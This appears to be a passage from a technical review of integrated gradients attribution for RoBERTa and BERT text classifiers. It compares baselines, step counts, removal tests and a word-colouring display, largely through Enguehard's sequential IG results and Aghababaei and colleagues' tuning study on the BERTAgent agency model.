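| RoBERTa, SST-2 | −1.44, 0.405, 0.226 | −1.62, 0.440, 0.216 | −1.35, 0.398, 0.244 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | −1.35, 0.441, 0.033 | −1.37, 0.404, 0.000 | −0.86, 0.291, 0.021 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.79, 0.354, 0.242 | −0.87, 0.361, 0.251 | −0.77, 0.318, 0.266 |

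With the mask baseline, SIG beats IG in 23 of 27 comparisons. The gains are clearest on BERT, where comprehensiveness rises by 0.047 to 0.083. On RoBERTa, comprehensiveness changes by +0.035, −0.037 and +0.007, an average of about +0.002.

Enguehard describes SIG as robust to the choice between mask and padding as the baseline. That is fair for DistilBERT and BERT, where comprehensiveness changes by less than 0.05, presumably because only one token is replaced and the rest of the sentence stays intact. But for RoBERTa on IMDB, comprehensiveness drops from 0.404 to 0.291.

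Changing either the baseline token or the path gives ordinary IG most of the benefit of changing both. For RoBERTa on SST-2, comprehensiveness rises from 0.227 to 0.405 when masks replace padding, to 0.398 when only the path changes, and to 0.440 when both change. The token is the obvious thing to try first, because changing it adds no computation, while the new path multiplies the computation by the number of words.

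### Steps and cost

Enguehard also varied the step count for BERT on SST-2, where sentences average about 25 words:

| Method | Steps per path | Gradients per sentence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | 50 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| IG | 250 | 250 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| SIG | 10 | about 250 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |
| SIG | 50 | about 1,250 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |

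Using 250 steps instead of 50 cut IG's delta by more than 80%, but comprehensiveness rose by only 0.007 and sufficiency got slightly worse. The extra steps evidently changed few of the words ranked in the top fifth. The smaller delta is still useful to someone who needs the scores themselves.

SIG's delta of nearly 5 has a different cause. It is the difference between the sum of all the word scores and the change from a fully masked text, which SIG doesn't guarantee will be equal. More steps won't remove the gap. time_interpret's *Source code for tint.attr.seq_ig*, the implementation in Enguehard's own library, returns this same delta on request, so a user who keeps adding steps to make it small may never succeed. The correct check is to compare each word's total with $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$, but anyone who has computed that difference already has the exact score. The code's description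 also names padding as the baseline, and the default is zero, so users have to supply the mask embedding.

On one Nvidia T4 graphics card, SIG took about an hour per model on each of SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 IMDB reviews, it took about five days with either BERT or RoBERTa, which is more than three and a half minutes per review. Enguehard recommends fewer steps for long texts. Occlusion would need even less computation and have no integration error.

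### When the test uses the same token as the baseline

A linear model shows how a removal test favours the baseline that uses the same token the test uses to replace words. Take $F(a, b) = 3a + 2b$ and the text (2, 3), and let the mask token have the value 1 in either position and the padding token −1. With the mask baseline, IG scores the words 3 and 4, which ranks the second word higher. With the padding baseline, it scores them 9 and 8, which ranks the first word higher. Replacing a word with either token lowers the output by exactly the word's IG score under that token's baseline, so only the baseline that matches the test ranks the words in the order of the drops it measures.

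The choice of replacement for the top words therefore matters. Sanyal and Ren's log-odds results have this problem because padding was both the replacement and the baseline. For comprehensiveness, they deleted the words instead. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* describes the top words as "masked" for both measures, but refers to Sanyal and Ren for details, so "masked" may just mean "removed". *Sequential Integrated Gradients* is equally vague. The removal measures in time_interpret use zero as the default replacement value, but users can change it, so the default doesn't establish what the paper's experiments used.

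Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same in the paper's mask and padding tables unless the test itself changed. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, comprehensiveness is 0.143 and sufficiency 0.438 in both tables, but log-odds goes from −0.438 with masks to −0.806 with padding. Across all nine classifiers, comprehensiveness never differs by more than 0.009, while log-odds often changes by a third or more. Log-odds was therefore probably computed with whichever token served as the baseline, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency probably by deletion.

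If so, the log-odds figures for masks and padding aren't comparable, but the rise in comprehensiveness from 0.227 to 0.405 doesn't come from a matching token. The mask also did better in a test that uses shortcuts planted in BERT and removes no words. However, Aghababaei and colleagues later found that the choice of baseline made little difference on a RoBERTa model of agency.

SIG has a further advantage in such tests because its scores are the results of a removal test. If the test masked only the top word, no other method could produce a larger average drop in $F$ than exact SIG, which by definition ranks first the word whose masking lowers $F$ most. Removing five words of 25 at once, or deleting words instead of masking them, weakens this advantage but probably doesn't eliminate it. SIG's lead over IG is therefore good evidence that it predicts the effect of removing words, but much weaker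 evidence about how to divide the output among them.

A fairer comparison would test every baseline three ways: replacing words with mask tokens, replacing them with padding, and deleting them. Winning only when the replacement is the baseline's own token is very weak evidence that the baseline gives better attributions.

### Is a mask a missing word?

The usual argument for using the mask as a baseline is based on its role in pre-training. Enguehard infers from this role that the mask's embedding is ideally as close to one word as to any other, but doesn't measure the distances.

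The argument is strongest for SIG, whose baselines are texts with one word masked. RoBERTa was pre-trained on texts with about 12% of their tokens replaced by masks. Those texts almost never consisted entirely of masks, as the starting point for ordinary IG does. An all-mask input contains little information beyond the length of the text.

A mask differs from the absence of a word because it marks a place where some word belongs, and pre-training taught the model to guess which one. In "a [mask] waste of two hours", the rest of the sentence already suggests an insult, so masking "tedious" may hardly change the output. The score then measures what the word adds to its context. That is useful to know, but a low score doesn't mean that "tedious" is neutral.

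Fine-tuning without masks adds another difficulty. Even if the model learned about masks in pre-training, the new classification layer has never been trained on the vectors that masked text produces.

### A model trained on every degree of masking

The case for the mask is much stronger for Steerling-8B, the language model that Guide Labs described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in August 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masks. Training divides each text into blocks, draws a random masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 for each block, and masks each token in the block with probability $t$. For a block of $b$ tokens, the probability that exactly $k$ become masks is

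$$\binom{b}{k}\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{b-k}\,dt = \frac{1}{b+1}.$$

During training, every number of masks in a block is equally likely, so a fully masked block is as common as a block with one mask. A long prompt made up entirely of masks is rarer because each block draws its own masking rate, but any pattern of masks can occur. Training can therefore include the baseline, but not the blends of mask and word along the path.

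*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires a faithful attribution to rest only on changes that training has prepared the model for. It defines a token's attribution as the change in the output logit when a baseline token replaces it, which equals SIG's total for a word. It then computes the scores with IG. The printed formula moves one token from the mask embedding to its own embedding but doesn't specify whether the other tokens move too. If they stay fixed, the scores are SIG scores and match the definition, but if all the tokens move together, the scores may not match it.

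A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier lacks both of Steerling's advantages. Its pre-training used only light masking, and its output layer was trained without masks, whereas Steerling's output is the prediction it learned to make from masked text. Guide Labs acknowledges that its approach gives weaker guarantees when applied only during fine-tuning, and cites the partly masked fine-tuning of Madsen and colleagues as an example.

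Someone who trains their own classifier can do the same. Someone with a finished classifier can run a rough check by masking 10%, 50% and then all of the words in some test texts and recording the outputs. If the predictions become less certain as more words are masked, the mask works roughly like missing information. If the classifier gives a fully masked text a confident negative prediction, the scores from that baseline partly reflect how the original text differs from one the model already classifies as a bad review.

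## Tuning the baseline and step count for a RoBERTa model of agency

Enguehard's results favoured the mask token as a baseline for RoBERTa sentiment classifiers. Aghababaei and colleagues found nearly the opposite on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how goal-directed a text is. When they removed words, the mask token did worst of their four baselines, by a small margin. They settled on zero vectors with 300 steps, although their measurements were partly inconsistent.

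### A model with a meaningful zero

In psychology, "agency" means the capacity to set goals and act on them. Earlier tools estimated it by counting words from a list, which causes errors when a word has several meanings. For *BERTAgent*, Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a transformer on texts that human coders had rated for agency. In four validation studies, its scores agreed more closely with related measures than the older tools' scores did, and were more distinct from unrelated measures.

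BERTAgent is a regression model, so it outputs one number instead of a score for each class. According to BERTAgent's source code, that number is the raw output of the last layer, with no sigmoid or softmax after it. (Aghababaei's master's thesis, which documents much of the code for the tuning study, mentions a sigmoid, but a sigmoid couldn't produce negative scores.) These examples come from BERTAgent's *Tutorial*:

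| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Striving to achieve my goals | 0.72 |
| We are motivated | 0.70 |
| They submitted a paper | 0.04 |
| This is a car, it runs on gas | 0.01 |
| Struggling to achieve my goals | −0.60 |
| We are not motivated | −0.80 |

Sentences that have nothing to do with agency score close to zero. If the baseline also scores zero, the attributions add up to the text's agency score, and a reader can interpret +0.3 for a word as 0.3 points of agency. The case for a near-zero baseline output is therefore stronger for this model than for most classifiers.

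### Four samples and four baselines

The test texts came from four collections:

| Sample | Items | Length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| #covid19 | 1,600 | 25–64 | Popular tweets from early 2020 |
| IMDB | 1,500 | 1–49 | Sentences from film reviews |
| Slurs | 1,335 | 5–40 | Sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression |
| Snippets | 300 | 2–14 | Very short tweets |

Aghababaei and colleagues drew about the same number of texts at each length within a sample. This makes it easy to see how length affects the results, but an average over all 4,735 texts doesn't represent any natural collection of texts. Snippets make up only 6% of the total, so the study often reports them separately.

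Each of the four baselines replaced every word's embedding with a single vector: the zero vector, the mask embedding, the padding embedding or the mean of all the embeddings in RoBERTa's table. The start and end markers stayed unchanged.

The thesis code looks up the word embeddings and passes them to the model, so the path starts before RoBERTa adds the position vectors and applies LayerNorm. Hugging Face's code then numbers the positions in order whatever the baseline, so padding doesn't disturb them. The position vectors also stay at full size, so LayerNorm doesn't undo the shrinking of the word embeddings towards zero. This may help explain why a zero baseline worked well here but often missed planted shortcuts in BERT, if the path in that test shrank the position vectors too.

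### What happened when they removed words

The researchers first measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using 300 integration steps. They removed or kept between 10% and 85% of the tokens, in increments of five percentage points, and averaged the change in the agency score over each sample.

The four baselines gave very similar curves. The mask was consistently the worst on both measures, at least when the test kept few tokens, and the other three were practically equal. Aghababaei and colleagues describe the mask's disadvantage as statistically significant but call the effect of the baseline weak. Each of the three larger samples had more than a thousand texts, so even a small difference can be significant.

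The thesis code deletes the tokens and joins the remaining ones instead of substituting a mask, padding token or zero vector. This makes the comparison fairer than many others, because no baseline can benefit from matching a replacement.

The sufficiency code wrongly drops the start marker in almost every case, because it keeps only the tokens with the largest absolute scores and the marker scores zero. RoBERTa's output layer uses whatever vector comes first, which is then the vector of an ordinary word. Comprehensiveness isn't affected, since removing the top tokens leaves the marker in place. If the published sufficiency curves came from this code, they deserve less weight than the comprehensiveness curves.

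Ranking by absolute score also has a drawback. Suppose one word adds 0.5 to the agency score and another subtracts 0.5, independently of each other. Both rank highly, but removing them together leaves the score unchanged, so the test shows no effect. With a signed ranking, only the first word would be removed, and the score would drop by 0.5. Absolute ranking is still reasonable for a regression model, where a user may care equally about words that raise the score and words that lower it.

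None of this explains why the mask did badly here but well in Enguehard's tests on RoBERTa. Those tests used a two-class sentiment model instead of a regression model, and measured changes in a class's probability instead of an agency score. Either difference might matter. The thesis suggests that the mask introduces artefacts or biases of the model, but the study doesn't test this.

### What the model outputs for each baseline

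The next measurement was the model's output at the baseline, $F(x_0)$, for texts of different lengths. Aghababaei and colleagues prefer low values, which must mean close to zero, since agency scores can be negative.

The zero baseline's output was the closest to zero at every length except a narrow range between 10 and 20 tokens. The mask's output hardly varied with length but was always further from zero than the zero baseline's. Padding and the mean embedding did poorly on very short and long texts and better in between. On long texts, the mean embedding had the highest output of all.

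They also divided the output by the number of tokens. This figure is useful because their display spreads any difference between the total attribution and the agency score evenly over the words. If the baseline scores 0.2, the display adds 0.04 to each word of a 5-word text and 0.005 to each word of a 40-word text.

A near-zero output makes the total easier to read, but it doesn't show that IG has divided the total correctly.

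### Why 50 steps looked as good as 300

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help choose the step count. The curves for 50, 100 and 300 steps were almost identical for the snippets with a zero baseline, and Aghababaei and colleagues saw the same with the other samples and baselines. The likely reason, according to the thesis, is that these tests depend only on how the tokens rank. Enguehard's results with BERT were similar.

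The approximation error was more informative. The study used box plots to compare the error at 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps. Zero and mask had the lowest errors, padding was slightly worse and the mean embedding was the worst. The baseline that came last in the removal tests was therefore joint best on this measure. The errors fell up to about 300 steps and then levelled off, especially for zero and mask. The researchers traced this to short sentences.

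This measure exaggerates errors when the output barely changes, so neutral sentences inflate the errors of any baseline with an output near zero. The zero baseline had low errors anyway, which is evidence in its favour.

The integration rule could matter as well. The paper prints a sum of $N + 1$ gradients, each with weight $1/N$. On a linear model, that sum would be too large by a factor of

$$\frac{N+1}{N},$$

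or 2% too large with 50 steps and 0.3% with 300. The thesis prints the ordinary right Riemann sum. Its code uses neither, because it calls Captum without naming a rule and so gets Gauss-Legendre, the default. Makino and colleagues found that Riemann sums had smaller errors than Gauss-Legendre on their RoBERTa classifiers, so the errors might level off at a different step count with another rule.

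A box plot also can't guarantee a small error for the next text. The steep stretches of the path differ from text to text, so the error needs to be checked for each text, even with a good general setting.

### Would another weighting choose differently?

Here are the results for the four baselines side by side:

| Baseline | Removal tests | Output at the baseline | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
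| Zero | Joint best | Closest to zero at nearly all lengths | Joint lowest |
| Mask | Worst, by a small margin | Steady, but further from zero | Joint lowest |
| Padding | Joint best | Far from zero for very short and long texts | Slightly higher |
| Mean embedding | Joint best | Similar to padding, highest for long texts | Highest |

The zero baseline is first or tied for first in every column, so changing the weights could produce ties but not a different overall winner. The mask would be an equally good choice if only approximation error mattered, as would padding or the mean embedding if only the removal tests mattered. Zero's clearest advantage is in the baseline output, which is also the measurement that gives the least evidence about whether individual scores are right. Without that measurement, zero leads padding only by a small difference in approximation error.

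The step count depends much more on the user's priorities. Fifty steps were enough to find the most influential words in these tests, and 300 steps take six times as many gradients. For reporting how many points of agency a word contributed, 300 is better because the amounts have to be accurate as well as the order. Aghababaei and colleagues wanted to colour words by amount, so 300 was sensible for them. Fifty was the lowest count they tried, so fewer might be enough for a ranking.

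### Comparison with other methods

They then compared IG with sequential IG, which gives each token its own path, and with two much faster methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT passes differences in activation back through the network. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the text and one or more baselines, as an approximation to Shapley values. The thesis reports these average times per text on the snippets, with 50 steps for the two IG methods:

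| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| IG | 0.454 |
| Sequential IG | 4.655 |

DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four samples. GradientSHAP's result may be due more to its settings than to the method. It took a tenth of the time of IG with 50 steps, which suggests it computed about five gradients per text. With a single zero baseline and no added noise, it would be IG with about five randomly placed steps. More samples might have narrowed the gap.

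Sequential IG took about ten times as long as IG, as expected for texts of 2 to 14 tokens, because it uses one path per token. The ratio should be closer to 50 for a tweet of 50 tokens. Sequential IG improved only comprehensiveness, and only on snippets of up to about 10 tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues concluded that the gain didn't justify the computation.

The study ran sequential IG with a zero baseline instead of the mask in Enguehard's design. Sequential IG had 50 steps on every sample except the snippets, where it had 300, while ordinary IG had 300 throughout. The step count probably made little difference, given how stable the rankings were. The baseline is a bigger limitation, because sequential IG would mask only one word at a time, leaving a sentence much like those in RoBERTa's pre-training, whereas the mask's poor results in this study came from masking every word at once. Sequential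 IG with masks would have been the obvious comparison.

The thesis is more favourable to sequential IG than the paper. It calls the method the most accurate and faithful of the four and rejects it only because it is slow. The paper reports the expected improvement only in the shortest texts. Both recommend ordinary IG, but someone who read only the thesis would think that this choice sacrifices some accuracy for speed.

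### From token scores to coloured words

Raw token scores are hard for a psychologist to read, so the researchers built a tool that turns them into coloured words. It uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find word boundaries and grammatical links. After adding the scores of the tokens in each word, the thesis code does the following:

1. It adds the same amount to every word, so that the total equals the agency score.
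2. It finds each negation, adds the scores of "not" and the words it belongs with, and gives the sum to every word in the group.
3. It sets to zero any score whose sign differs from that of the agency score.
4. It rescales the words so that the strongest one equals the agency score.

Adding token scores preserves the total. The first numbered step sets the total to the agency score, and the rest generally change it. Take the sentence "These people are not lazy" with some invented scores, an agency score of 0.60 and a baseline output of 0.10:

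| After | These | people | are | not | lazy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tokens | 0.03 | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adjusting the total | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| Grouping the negation | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Deleting opposite signs | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| Rescaling | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.84 |

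The final scores add up to three times the agency score. This is harmless if the reader only looks at the colours, but the numbers should not be quoted as contributions.

The adjustment in the first step deserves some caution. If $\delta$ is the convergence delta and the text has $n$ words, each word receives

$$\frac{F(x) - \sum_i a_i}{n} = \frac{F(x_0) - \delta}{n},$$

where $a_i$ is the score of word $i$. The adjustment therefore covers up the integration error along with the baseline output. The thesis code doesn't ask Captum for the delta either, so someone who sees only the display has no way of noticing that a text needed more steps. A constant can also change the sign of a word that scored close to zero, and the third step may then delete it.

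Grouping negations is a good idea. IG gives each word one score and can't show directly that "not" reverses "lazy", but the group's sum is a legitimate share of the output. The paper describes linking the words and giving them their combined score, which would preserve the total if the display treated the group as one unit. The code instead copies the sum to each word, so the score of a three-word group is counted three times. Showing "are not lazy" as a single block with a score of 0.70 would fix this.

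Whether to remove word scores whose sign is opposite to the sentence's score depends on who the display is for. In "This person is far from being lazy!", "lazy" gets a negative score although the sentence as a whole scores positive. Aghababaei and colleagues remove that score because it might confuse readers. Someone checking the model for mistakes would want to see it, because it shows that "lazy" pulled the sentence's score down.

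### Do people agree with the highlights?

To see whether the coloured words made sense to people, the researchers used 802 short texts written to mobilize readers on a social issue. Each text's writer and at least two other readers marked the passages they thought most effective. If agency helps to mobilize people, the marked words should express a lot of agency.

For each sentence in which people had marked words, the study compared the agency score captured by those words with the most that the same number of words could have captured. The marked words captured more than 40% of this maximum, even when people had marked only a small part of the sentence. When the markings were short, random words captured about 40% as much as the marked words, or about 16% of the maximum.

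The paper defines the maximum as the sum of the strongest words' attributions, wherever those words are, while the thesis defines it as the best unbroken stretch of words. People tend to mark whole phrases, so the thesis definition is the fairer standard, and the same markings would look better against it.

A highlighted word can look wrong for three reasons. BERTAgent may have relied on a word that it shouldn't have, in which case the attribution is correct. IG may have overstated the word's contribution. Or the display may misrepresent the attribution, as when it colours "are" as strongly as "not" in the example above. Readers can't tell these apart from the colours alone, but deleting the highlighted word and checking whether the agency score changes would help to identify the cause.

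The comparison with human markings tests plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looks right to people. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong, so high agreement with people supports the combination of BERTAgent, IG and the display as a whole. It doesn't show that zero was a better baseline than padding, because the researchers compared only the settings they had already chosen with the human markings.

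### Applying this to an ordinary classifier

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, warn against treating regression and classification alike. In their account, a classifier has an obvious reference point in its decision boundary, where the output is zero, but a regression model generally doesn't, so the user should choose a reference value that fits the question. For example, to find out why a house costs more than others in its street, the user would compare its price with theirs rather than with zero.

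BERTAgent is unusually easy for a regression model in this respect, because zero on its scale means neutral. RoBERTa classifiers are harder than Letzgus and colleagues' description suggests. Letzgus and colleagues assume a single output that is positive for one class and negative for the other, but RoBERTa classifiers usually have a separate logit for each class, and the zero point of a logit is arbitrary.

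The trouble goes beyond where zero lies. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since IG is linear, the scores for class $c$ become

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F_c + g) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F_c) + \mathrm{IG}_i(g).$$

For example, $g$ could be 5 if the text contains "the" and change smoothly to 0 as the path removes that word. IG would then give "the" an extra 5 points for every class, although the word's effect on the probabilities hasn't changed. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes a similar point about training. Two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients, and so very different highlights.

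Explaining the probability avoids this, but IG on probabilities was worse at finding planted shortcuts in BERT. For two classes, the difference between the logits avoids both problems:

$$F_a - F_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The function $g$ cancels, so two models with the same probabilities everywhere along the path get the same scores. The difference also doesn't flatten just because the probability is close to 1. With more than two classes, the user must choose which two to compare, such as the predicted class and the runner-up.

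With this output, zero means the model is undecided between the two classes, which is the closest equivalent to BERTAgent's neutral zero. But a zero-vector baseline won't necessarily produce an output of zero. A sentiment classifier might well give that baseline a difference of −2. BERTAgent's display would then add −0.2 to every word of a ten-word review, although the −2 doesn't come from those words. It would be clearer to show the baseline output separately, as the starting value.

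Aghababaei and colleagues applied IG to ordinary RoBERTa classifiers, but for a different purpose. They trained the classifiers on 336 accounts of verbal aggression until every training text was labelled correctly, then listed the words with the highest scores for each label. Many of the words fit, such as "boss" and "supervisor" for aggressors who were acquaintances, but others are odd. "Pizza" is among the top words for unknown aggressors, medium shame, high fear and high objectification. The thesis suggests that such words take on social connotations in context, but a model that has memorized its training texts may link "pizza" to these labels only because one or two of the texts mention it. The study reports no comparison of baselines or step counts for these classifiers, so it provides no evidence that the BERTAgent settings carry over to them.

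The tuning procedure transfers better than the specific settings. Running four baselines at several step counts on a few hundred texts is practical, because at 0.45 seconds per short text, 50-step IG on 300 snippets takes just over two minutes per baseline. For a classifier, the tests should use a difference of logits as the output and keep the start marker in every shortened text. They should also rank words by signed score if the aim is to find support for the predicted class.
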